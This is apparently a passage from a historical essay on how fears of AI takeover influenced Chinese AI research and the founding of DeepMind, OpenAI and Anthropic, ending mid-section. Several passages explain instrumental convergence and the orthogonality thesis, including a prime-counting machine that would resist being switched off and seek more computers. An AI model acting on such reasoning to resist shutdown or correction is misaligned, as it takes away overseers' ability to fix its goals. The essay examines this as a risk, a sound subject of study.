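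Jiang and two colleagues told American readers in *Artificial Intelligence Research in the People's Republic of China* (1983) that AI research in the country had been "very active" since the 1970s. That description was generous, since radicals had attacked Jiang himself for working on AI during that decade.

The largest sums came from the 863 programme, named after its date, March 1986. Four senior scientists wrote to Deng that China would fall behind unless it spent more on advanced research. They were responding to new technology programmes abroad, especially the American missile defence plan known as Star Wars. A relative of Deng's delivered the letter, and Deng approved the proposal within two days.

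Deng earmarked more than 10 billion yuan for the programme, equal to 5% of government spending in 1986. The money had to last 15 years, so it averaged about a third of 1% of the 1986 budget per year. It also had to pay for biotechnology, space, energy, defence and new materials. AI's share supported intelligent computers, robots and information processing. Scientists made the decisions within the programme. Jiang became one of its seven chief scientists, and Zhang Bo served on its expert group for intelligent robots.

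Jiang wanted robots in factories, and the objections he faced were economic. Critics asked why a country with so many cheap workers needed automation. He replied that it would become profitable as industry advanced, and that China would eventually run short of workers for dangerous jobs such as mining. Foreign suppliers were also unreliable. In 1991 the United States tightened its export controls and cut off sales of the driverless vehicles that a car plant in Shenyang had been using. Jiang's institute had a Chinese replacement running on the factory floor by 1993.

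The 863 petitioners and Jiang therefore feared that China would fall behind. Cade had described a similar race in 1966, but he expected the machines to end up making the decisions. The petitioners and Jiang saw the machines as tools of national power and did not fear the race itself.

Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998. Like the state, it funded research for practical reasons, as it wanted work it could use in its products and access to talented Chinese graduates.

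The public case for AI had changed little by the 2000s. In *在若干高校设置"智能科学与技术"本科专业的建议*, Zhong Yixin and three colleagues (2005) asked the education authorities to let more universities offer degrees in the subject. They cited its importance for the economy, society and national defence, and discussed whether the graduates would find jobs. The petition shows which arguments experienced researchers expected to persuade officials, though a request for new degree courses was an unlikely place to discuss human extinction.

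### Did anyone write about machine takeover?

There is very little evidence that people in China discussed machine takeover in these decades. It includes the magazine article that treated superhuman machines as absurd, which is almost the opposite of a warning. Cao and colleagues collected about 400 Chinese articles on AI from 1958 to 1985 and listed 22 frequent terms. The list includes "expert system", "epistemology" and "cognitive psychology", but no term for danger or loss of control.

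That absence is weak evidence. A rare essay on the subject would not affect a list of common terms, and Cao and colleagues warn that the database is missing an unknown amount of print from the period. Good's paper would not have made "extinction" a frequent keyword in American journals either. Only a search of Chinese journals, popular science and fiction for the idea itself could show that nobody wrote about it.

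The technical literature gives more detail about what Chinese researchers were learning from abroad. An early survey of foreign work, *Artificial Intelligence (the State of the Art in Foreign Countries)*, has five headings: models of the brain, simulation of thought, pattern recognition, natural language and intelligent robots. A reader could learn from the survey what American laboratories were doing without learning that Wiener or Good had been afraid of it. Most American students probably learned the subject in much the same way, though they could more easily come across the warnings in magazines and novels.

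Chinese scientists also had reasons to think that powerful AI was far off. Shi Chunyi, Xu Zhuoqun and Lu Ruqian reviewed AI research in *人工智能进展*, which seems to date from the early 1990s. They welcomed recent progress in machine learning and common-sense reasoning but saw no major breakthrough, and told the field to reflect on this. Their view fits Chan's explanation for the calm of today's Chinese founders better than the American pioneers did, although slow progress had not reassured Vinge.

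Wang describes a "socialist line on technology" in Chinese popular science and science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, which was enthusiastic about what machines could do. In this view, technical progress was meant to create "new people" who would build and operate machines for a new society, not to replace human labour. A story in which machines took over would have fitted badly with this. In 1983 a Party campaign condemned science fiction as "spiritual pollution", and the genre did not recover until the late 1980s. The authorities largely shielded scientists from the campaign, so it probably discouraged speculation about the future more than practical research.

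Qian did consider one danger of computers, their use for surveillance. In 1984 he and a co-author argued that the working class could use the same tools as the bourgeoisie and that technology would extend its reach. This argument is close to Robert Fano's comparison of a computer to a knife, but adds a Marxist concern with class. If a machine is only a tool, what matters is which class holds it, and there is no reason to ask what the machine might do by itself.

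### Two possible exceptions

Hugo de Garis, a Western computer scientist who tried to build artificial brains, is the more interesting of two apparent exceptions. He predicted that humanity would fight a terrible war over whether to create godlike machines. Wuhan University and then Xiamen University employed him between about 2006 and 2010, even though he said this in public. But he had formed his views before he arrived, and the universities wanted his technical work. His employment alone does not show that colleagues or students came to share his fears, so it is not evidence of Chinese concern.

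The other is Hu Jiaqi, a Chinese businessman and writer who says that the authorities banned his book *Saving Humanity*. The claim comes from his own publicity, without independent confirmation. If true, it would show that at least one person in China was writing about human extinction and met with official hostility. It would not show that the authorities banned the book because of its subject, since Chinese censors can object to a book on many other grounds. Hu also worked outside the AI profession and had no part in founding its institutions.

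The argument for an intelligence explosion reached a large Chinese audience only after this period, in February 2015, when a translation of a long American blog post about superintelligence spread widely on the messaging service WeChat. Wang Weilian (2015), in *奇点理论*, reported that the post had astonished ordinary readers, some of whom wondered whether humanity could only wait to die. Wang, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, asked in his title whether the theory of the singularity was science or junk. He traced the idea back to Vinge and said the post mixed in scientific fantasies.

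## From internet mailing lists to DeepMind, 2000 to 2014

English-speaking enthusiasts had been discussing the argument for an intelligence explosion by email for more than twenty years when it reached readers on WeChat in 2015. A few of them had also helped launch DeepMind, which set out to build human-level AI and which Google had already bought.

### The Extropians and the Singularity Institute

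One of the first of these email groups belonged to the Extropians, who gathered around the philosopher Max More in California. They were transhumanists, who favour using technology to exceed human biological limits. They discussed freezing the dead for later revival, building machines atom by atom, and Vinge's singularity, and most were very hopeful about all of it. On the list a teenager could argue with professors, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American who had not been to high school, did for several years.

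Yudkowsky met the internet entrepreneur Brian Atkins there, and in July 2000 they founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Both believed that with enough effort people could build a "seed AI" within a few decades, a program just intelligent enough to improve its own design and then do the rest of the work itself. The institute's original purpose was to speed up AI development, according to LittleSis, a database of influential people and organisations. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which uses the institute's later name, records that Yudkowsky wrote documents between 1998 and 2002 about how to design a superhuman AI.

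Yudkowsky also ran a mailing list called SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", the top of his scale of how strange a future a person could discuss without alarm. Subscribers were supposed to be comfortable with superintelligence already, so they could go straight to discussing what to do about it. But as a result, they probably scrutinized the premises less than a hostile audience would have.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

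At first Yudkowsky saw little reason to hesitate. He accepted that other technologies might wipe out humanity, but thought that if people survived until the singularity, it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost".

By 2001, Yudkowsky had begun to treat it as an open question whether a mind more intelligent than ours would be benevolent or hostile. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described design features that might make such a mind "Friendly". But he did not slow down. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled that even then he did not really believe he could fail. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents happen and still doesn't wear a seat belt.

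In late 2002 he reviewed his proposals from 1997 and concluded that, so far as they made sense at all, they would have killed everyone. By then he thought of intelligence as the ability to steer the world towards a small target among a vast number of possible outcomes. A machine can be very good at steering towards the wrong target, and people would not survive if it reached most of the possible targets. He decided that he had to stop and admit that he was not ready to write any code, although he knew he would lose standing among people who wanted to build AGI. By 2005 the institute had made the dangers of AI its main concern.

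Yudkowsky wrote this account six years after the event, and people tend to tidy up conversion stories like this one. His 2001 paper is better evidence because it dates from the time. It confirms that he was already worried about safety before the moment of realization he later described. It also shows that the founders of his institute wanted superintelligence and became frightened of it only while they were trying to work out how to make it.

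### Bostrom and two claims about goals

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher and another transhumanist, introduced terms that academics could use to discuss the worry. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) listed machine intelligence alongside nuclear war and nanotechnology as a threat to humanity's whole future. The paper began as a talk at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promoted nanotechnology. In *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, a note to the institute's members, Bostrom said that humanity had a substantial chance of succumbing to an existential risk.

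Bostrom argued that ordinary risk management does not work for such threats. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to study an extinction. In one of his examples, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculator to do so, killing that person in the process. The example is a larger-scale version of Wiener's bottle factory, in which the machine bankrupts its owner.

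Bostrom later argued that a highly intelligent machine could do something that seems stupid to us, because it would not be stupid given the machine's goal. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, summarises it as the idea that the final goals of artificial agents are independent of their levels of intelligence. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence that scores every plan by how much it would increase human happiness, and chooses the plan with the highest score. If a minus sign were put in front of the score, the machine would understand the world just as well but would use that understanding to make people miserable.

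The minus sign shows that such a machine is possible, but it is weak evidence that anyone will build one, because developers choose goals they think they want and then test the result. The thesis does rule out the comforting idea, which Yudkowsky once held, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it.

The other claim is that a machine that plans ahead would have a reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire more computers, whatever its goal, as long as the goal is open-ended, with few exceptions. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later called it *instrumental convergence*. Imagine a machine that gets one point for every prime number it finds, and finds 1,000 a day. If its operators switch it off after ten days, it will have 10,000 points. If it can stop them from doing so for a year, it will have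 365,000, and with a second computer of the same speed it could have twice as many. Survival and more computers would both raise its score, even though the scoring rule mentions neither.

The argument depends heavily on the goal being open-ended. If the machine's goal is to find ten primes and then stop, it gains very little by resisting its operators. The argument also assumes that the machine plans far ahead and understands that it can be switched off. Even a machine with a reason to resist may not be able to.

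The claims are more worrying when combined. If intelligence does not bring good goals, developers have to supply them, and they will probably make mistakes. Engineers normally fix mistakes after they notice them, but a machine with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to prevent the repair. Good had warned in 1970 that a clever machine might get round its off switch. Omohundro and Bostrom explained why it would want to, without assuming that it feared death or wanted power for its own sake.

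### Shane Legg

Shane Legg, a New Zealander, connected these discussions with a company. He told TIME in 2023 that he was a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who looked forward to the singularity. Legg concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and he never changed the date. He worked for Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur, in New York, and later recalled hearing Yudkowsky speak there in about 2000. In 2002 he suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", unaware that a physicist had used it five years earlier, and he and Goertzel popularized it.

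In 2003 Legg went back to university, in Lugano in Switzerland, to study under Marcus Hutter. His doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), is about perfect agents, imaginary programs that learn to do as well as possible in a world they know nothing about. Legg and Hutter had collected definitions of intelligence from across the cognitive sciences and, as Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) note, found that they converged on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The two men turned this into a formula:

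Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game of chess or a stock market. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate. If an agent scores 0.8 in an environment with a one-bit description and 0.4 in another with a three-bit description, those scores add 0.4 and 0.05 to its intelligence.

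Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, would get the highest possible total reward. Nobody can build it because it needs infinite computing power. The formula does not specify what the reward is for. AIXI would be equally intelligent whether someone rewarded it for curing diseases or for causing them. For this reason, Armstrong uses AIXI as one of his examples of a superintelligent agent that could have almost any goal.

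The agents in Legg's thesis act on the world and do whatever brings the most reward, whereas Wu Wenjun's theorem-proving programs in China only did algebra. It is much easier to imagine losing control of such agents, as Legg did. Part of his thesis discusses what superintelligent machines might mean for the world and whether the subject deserved more study. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize.

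But Legg disagreed with Yudkowsky about what to do. They argued about it in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, apparently in the autumn of 2008. This was about two years before Legg co-founded DeepMind, and he in effect made the case for founding a company like it. Yudkowsky's plan, as Legg understood it, was to solve the problem of safety completely before building a powerful AGI. Legg thought somebody else would probably get there first, because Yudkowsky's group was small and had set itself a harder version of the problem than its rivals had. Most AI researchers he talked to about safety thought the idea was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligence within decades. He therefore wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one that almost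 certainly would.

A commenter, Vladimir, objected that there is no point in arriving first unless you know that your plan would lead to a good outcome. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in the post, writing that AGI researchers found it easy to imagine a rival beating them and very hard to imagine killing six billion people by mistake, and that even the best available project could still fail.

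Their disagreement can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose that a carelessly built AGI has a 90% chance of killing everyone and that Legg's would have a 60% chance. If someone else would build one at about the same time anyway, Legg saves a great many lives on average by getting there first. But if his work brings AGI forward by ten years, others lose ten years in which they might have found a design with only a 5% chance of killing everyone. Legg's argument therefore requires that AGI was coming soon regardless of his work and that his team would be more careful than the one it displaced, neither of which he could show in 2008.

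Legg's comments are still valuable evidence, because he wrote them before he had a company to defend. Safety was not his only interest, though. When Despres asked what he was working on in the undated *Interview with Shane Legg*, Legg listed financial markets and two technical subjects before the safety of advanced AI.

People more often quote a later interview, from 2011, in which Legg answered questions by email for LessWrong, the forum that had grown up around Yudkowsky's writing. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and ranked an engineered disease a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He thought that if AI researchers in general began to worry, large companies and governments might panic in secret and start an arms race. DeepMind was already a year old,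 but the interviewer introduced Legg as a theorist and did not mention the company.

### What the profession thought

In 2009, the year after Legg finished his thesis, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main professional body for AI researchers in the United States, reported on the same fears and mostly dismissed them. Its president at the time, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, had set up a panel in 2008 with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. The association's page *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists the 25 participants, who were distinguished researchers. One of them, Andrew Ng, became chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu in 2014. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Legg were not on the panel.

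The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. Some members wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" better, and the panel supported work on checking how complex systems behave. But the group studying these fears also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and focusing on more immediate practical problems. Other members studied privacy, criminal uses of AI, and who should pay when an autonomous system does damage.

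Horvitz and Selman's interim report does not explain why the radical outcomes were unlikely. The closest it comes is a remark that AI scientists openly called the field's progress somewhat disappointing. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them alarmist. Five years on, he wrote, many researchers felt differently, mainly because computers were finally learning to see. If so, the panel had been confident largely because progress was slow, which is also how Chan explains why Chinese founders are calm today.

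Many researchers remained unconvinced. Legg said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both thought his forecast for 2028 was "pretty crazy" until they changed their minds in 2023. Oren Etzioni, who had sat on the panel, later described the fear of intelligent machines as a "Frankenstein complex", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Horvitz remained interested in the long term, and his *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) traced that much broader project back to his panel. But in 2009 an AI researcher who wanted to start a company because AI might kill everyone could expect little help from colleagues.

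### Who paid for DeepMind

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both were researchers. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a computer game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience. He and Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a progressive activist and childhood friend of Hassabis. They planned to "solve intelligence" by building AGI, then use it to solve humanity's other problems.

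Fear was therefore only part of why DeepMind was founded, and it is best documented for Legg. Hassabis mainly wanted AGI as a tool for science. Penguin Random House, which publishes Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, describes his ultimate goal as unravelling the mysteries of biology and physics and bringing about "super-abundance". Mallaby talked to Hassabis for over thirty hours, but long after the founding, so what Hassabis told him is an origin story in the sense used here.

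The founders needed a rich investor who already believed in AGI, because someone who thought it was a century away had no reason to fund their work. The Singularity Institute had brought such people together at the Singularity Summit, a conference it had held since 2006. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, supported the conference and also gave money to the institute. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the summit in 2010 and met Thiel at a party at his house.

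Hassabis had been preparing for a year. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but very different strengths, and did not mention his company. According to Business Insider, Thiel invited the founders back the next day and eventually invested about $2.25 million. The magazine article *DeepMind and Google* puts his share at £1.4m of the first £2m, roughly the same amount.

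At the 2009 summit, Thiel had said that his biggest worry about the future was that the singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. The community that worried about superintelligence had found DeepMind its first large investor, but he wanted superintelligence sooner and was not investing out of fear.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, had the opposite motive. He read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and sought him out. In August 2011 he told a conference in Copenhagen that he had no doubt people would soon create an AI superior to themselves, and that he was afraid it would wipe them out. A member of the audience described the talk in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) and admitted to having nothing intelligent to tell him. Tallinn's fund joined DeepMind's second and third rounds of investment and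 ended up with about 1% of the company. He has said he makes such investments to have a voice on safety inside the companies that matter. But a 1% stake gives an investor little influence, and a company can use the money to develop AI faster.

LittleSis lists Elon Musk and Horizons Ventures among DeepMind's other early owners. Horizons is the investment firm of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, so at least some Chinese money was available for a company that openly aimed to build AGI.

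The Critic, a British magazine, gives a sceptical version of this history, in which computer superintelligence was a fringe concern until money from Thiel, Musk, Google's co-founder Larry Page and the rationalist movement brought it into the mainstream. The magazine is right about how the idea spread. Amateurs, philosophers, a doctoral student with an unusual subject and a few rich men carried it from the Extropians' list to DeepMind, while the profession's own panel was advising calm. But the magazine overstates how worried the funders were. Thiel, Tallinn and the founders all believed that AGI was possible within their lifetimes, but they disagreed about how frightening that was.

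Legg, who led DeepMind's technical safety team, tried to make sure that employees had thought about AGI. In job interviews he often raised how soon it might arrive and what it might do, to see how applicants reacted. Many found the subject "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, who became chief operating officer, told TIME that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future.

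### The terms of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600m, and the early investors made a 5,000% return. Facebook had offered more. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography says that Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy the company. According to the review, Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and accounts conflict over whether Google or Musk offered DeepMind more independence.

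The founders also asked Google to ban military and intelligence use of DeepMind's technology and to set up an ethics board to oversee how Google used it. Google agreed. These were unusual conditions for a start-up to set, and they suggest that the founders did not talk about danger only to attract investors, who were about to be paid. But the terms dealt mostly with who would use powerful AI and for what. A ban on military use would not prevent a machine from escaping everyone's control, and an ethics board could help with that only if it had the power to stop a project.

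Google never announced who was on the board, and the board had little visible effect on what the company did. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give them more control over their research, but Google ended the talks in 2021 without granting it. By that time DeepMind depended on Google for money and computers, so its founders had little to bargain with except the threat to leave. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory.

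The limit on military work did not last as a general rule either. In 2018, after staff protests over a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. Hassabis and a co-author explained the new policy in a blog post, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead.

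## The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2014 to 2022

In 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which brought fears discussed on a few mailing lists to a much larger public. The book became a New York Times best-seller, although The New Yorker described it as a "dense meditation". Bostrom argued that true AI might be more dangerous than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. He also thought the first superintelligence might get so far ahead of everything else that its goals, or its owner's, would determine the future, which gave readers who agreed with him good reason to care who built it.

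In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who had these fears. The AI profession's 2009 panel had discussed the same fears without including Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, gave the institute $10 million for research grants. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's institute at Oxford each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so Musk's gift could have funded both for about five years.

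### Altman's essay and his email to Musk

Sam Altman was running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, when he published the first part of his essay in February 2015. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the subject. His own argument starts from the "fitness function", the score that a program is designed to raise. As a student at Stanford, he had learned that programs often raise their scores in ways nobody predicted. He expected survival to help a program achieve many different goals, as Omohundro had argued, and warned that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical".

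Altman thought superhuman machines were probably still decades away. But he called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that such machines would be very dangerous and then take comfort in believing they were far off or impossible. Chan finds roughly the same attitude among Chinese founders today.

In the second part of his 2015 essay *Machine Intelligence*, Sam Altman asked governments to regulate AI. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain level of capability, developers might have to work on computers with no outside connection, get a person's approval for each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code. Altman doubted that these measures would prevent more than accidental errors, but he hoped that regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys".

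He thanked seven people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic; Holden Karnofsky, who would soon direct a large grant to OpenAI; and Luke Muehlhauser of Yudkowsky's institute. The founders of these organisations did not come to their fears independently.

On 25 May Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a non-profit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like the staff of a successful start-up if the project worked. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange is in *OpenAI email archives*, a LessWrong compilation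 of emails made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog posts.

A month later Altman had a more definite plan. He wanted the project to build the first general AI, use it for "individual empowerment", and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". A board of five would decide when it was not obvious what would be good for the world. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Musk agreed to the whole plan.

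### Fear of a dictator

OpenAI announced its existence on 11 December 2015, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. In their emails the founders discussed who would control powerful AI far more than they discussed extinction. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He put DeepMind's chance of succeeding within two or three years at more than 10%.

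Musk's colleagues developed the same fear about him. In 2017 the founders agreed that a non-profit could not raise enough money, and Musk asked for a majority of the shares in a new company and for initial control of it, which he said would "change quickly". Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's daily work, answered that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that it would be unwise to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator. They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk broke off the talks the same afternoon and left the board in February 2018.

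A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential risk in the sense used here, because humanity would lose most of its future, but people would still be alive. The two dangers also call for different remedies. Spreading AI widely makes it harder for one person to dominate everyone else, but it gives more people the chance to build something nobody can control. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open*, written just after the launch, makes this objection with a story. People who fear that one country will monopolise atomic weapons post instructions for a cheap bomb to every household in the world, and the world blows up within a week.

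Someone sent Musk the essay in January 2016, and Sutskever replied to it privately. He conceded that openness could help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware if capability rose very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that the word "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being, he thought sharing was the right policy because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" to the message.

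### What Musk told the jury

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its purpose as a charity. Testifying at the trial in April 2026, he told the jury, "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word describes someone who prefers humans to the digital beings of the future. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk recalls asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. Page supposedly said that this would be fine so long as AI survived.

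Musk told this origin story more than ten years later, while he was suing his co-founders. Its date is uncertain, since Musk put the conversation in 2015 and his biographer Walter Isaacson put it in 2013. The emails confirm that fear of Google was a founding motive, but they don't confirm the insult. Other evidence from before the trial also supports that motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Musk and Altman became close in 2015 when they agreed to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook.

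OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suffering from "sour grapes". Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). An OpenAI employee told the court that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

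Fortune (2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's claims in May after two hours because he had sued too late. The Decoder (2026) adds that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit, and that Musk planned to appeal. The verdict is therefore not evidence of whether the founders meant what they wrote in 2015.

### Open Philanthropy's grant and OpenAI's charter

In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, agreed to give OpenAI $30 million over three years. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, and one of its main causes is reducing the risk of human extinction. In exchange for the money, Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee its safety work.

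Open Philanthropy explained the grant in *OpenAI general support* (2017). It reasoned that if AI that could transform the world arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Such companies could also host safety research and make it respectable. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement. It also disclosed that Amodei, by then a researcher at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made it harder for Karnofsky to judge OpenAI impartially, though they do not show that the grant was a mistake.

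OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, according to Willison (2026). The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The founders worried about a race that would leave no time for safety. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a rival with "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

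OpenAI promised to give up in favour of a safety-conscious competitor, a promise few companies have ever made. But it would decide for itself whether a rival qualified, and its founders had started it because they distrusted their strongest rival. They also wrote in the charter that OpenAI had to be on the "cutting edge" of AI, since advocacy alone "would be insufficient". Because OpenAI had to stay near the front, it could always find reasons to think that the group ahead did not deserve its help.

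Staying near the front of AI research was expensive. In December 2018 Musk wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it", and he put OpenAI's chance of mattering without such a change at 0%. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company whose first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. Microsoft invested in it that summer.

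### Amodei's departure

Amodei had joined OpenAI in 2016, rose to vice-president of research, and did much of the work behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, the predecessors of ChatGPT. During the negotiations with Microsoft he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. At the top was the promise to stop and assist a safer rival, and Altman accepted it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block any OpenAI merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed", he recalled. Altman denied that the provision existed, even after Amodei read it aloud to him. This account comes from an investigation by the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman says he does not remember the episode.

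Amodei, his sister and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting, describes a personal falling-out that grew into an ideological split. Both probably contributed to the departures. Farrow and Marantz drew on Amodei's notes, which are better evidence than his memories but still give only one side of the quarrel. The best evidence that his concern was long-standing is that Altman thanked him "especially" for his help with the 2015 essay, before either of them worked at OpenAI.

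Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind because he was afraid of AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Moskovitz also invested. DeepMind's first large investor had wanted the singularity to come sooner, but Anthropic's founders could now raise money from rich people who shared their fears. Their position was much like Altman's in 2015, except that they thought OpenAI, rather than Google, should not be the first to build advanced AI.

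### "Better us than them"

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not agree about everything, but those who feared AI justified building it in much the same way. Their argument has five premises:

1. People will build AGI, probably within the founders' lifetimes.
2. It could kill everyone, or give someone permanent power over everyone else.
3. Nobody can stop people from developing it.
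4. Whoever builds it first will largely determine what happens next.
5. We would be more careful than the likely winner, which in 2015 was Google.

It follows, the founders thought, that they should try to build it first.

The founders were right to take AGI seriously in 2015, but some of the dates they predicted were wrong. In July 2017 Sutskever predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, which did not happen. He also predicted convincing chatbots in the same period. They arrived a little late, but much greater computing power made them possible, as he had said it would.

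Bostrom's and Omohundro's arguments about goals only partly support the second premise, since they show that a catastrophe is possible but not how likely it is. Even a 5% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort to avoid it. But this premise can also count against the conclusion, because the more dangerous AGI is when careful people build it, the more reason they have not to build it.

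Altman gave Musk no argument for the third premise. A few months earlier, he had proposed that governments require a person's approval for each round of an AI's self-improvement, and governments that could enforce such a rule could presumably slow AI down a good deal. He also told Musk that he could recruit many of the "top ~50" researchers. If the field depended on so few people, their decisions about whether to take part mattered. The argument requires that somebody else would build AGI almost as soon without the founders, but they mostly had evidence only that somebody would build it eventually.

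The fourth premise depends on how fast capability rises. In an intelligence explosion, a group that is a month ahead might soon be impossible to catch. If progress is gradual, several companies will have similar systems at any time, and the leader will influence customs and laws without deciding everyone's fate. OpenAI's founders relied on both assumptions. Altman wanted to create the first general AI, while Brockman argued in 2016 that many AI agents with "about the same capabilities" could keep any bad actor in check. Both could happen only if whoever built general AI first gave away their advantage.

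Later events have weakened the fifth premise most. In 2015 OpenAI's founders were afraid of DeepMind, even though Shane Legg had used the same argument to justify a company like DeepMind. Amodei's group then left OpenAI because they no longer trusted its leaders on safety, and Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started a rival company, xAI. Each group could believe in its own good intentions more easily than it could check its rivals', but they cannot all have been the most careful.

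The need for money also changes what careful people do, so a new company's caution at its founding is a poor guide to how careful it will be once it has shareholders. Tech Brew reports that OpenAI has closed most of its safety teams, and Gioino (2026) reports that it removed the safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles in *Our principles* (Altman 2026). Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* describes their treatment of competition as a reversal of the charter.

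### Does a careful entrant speed up the race?

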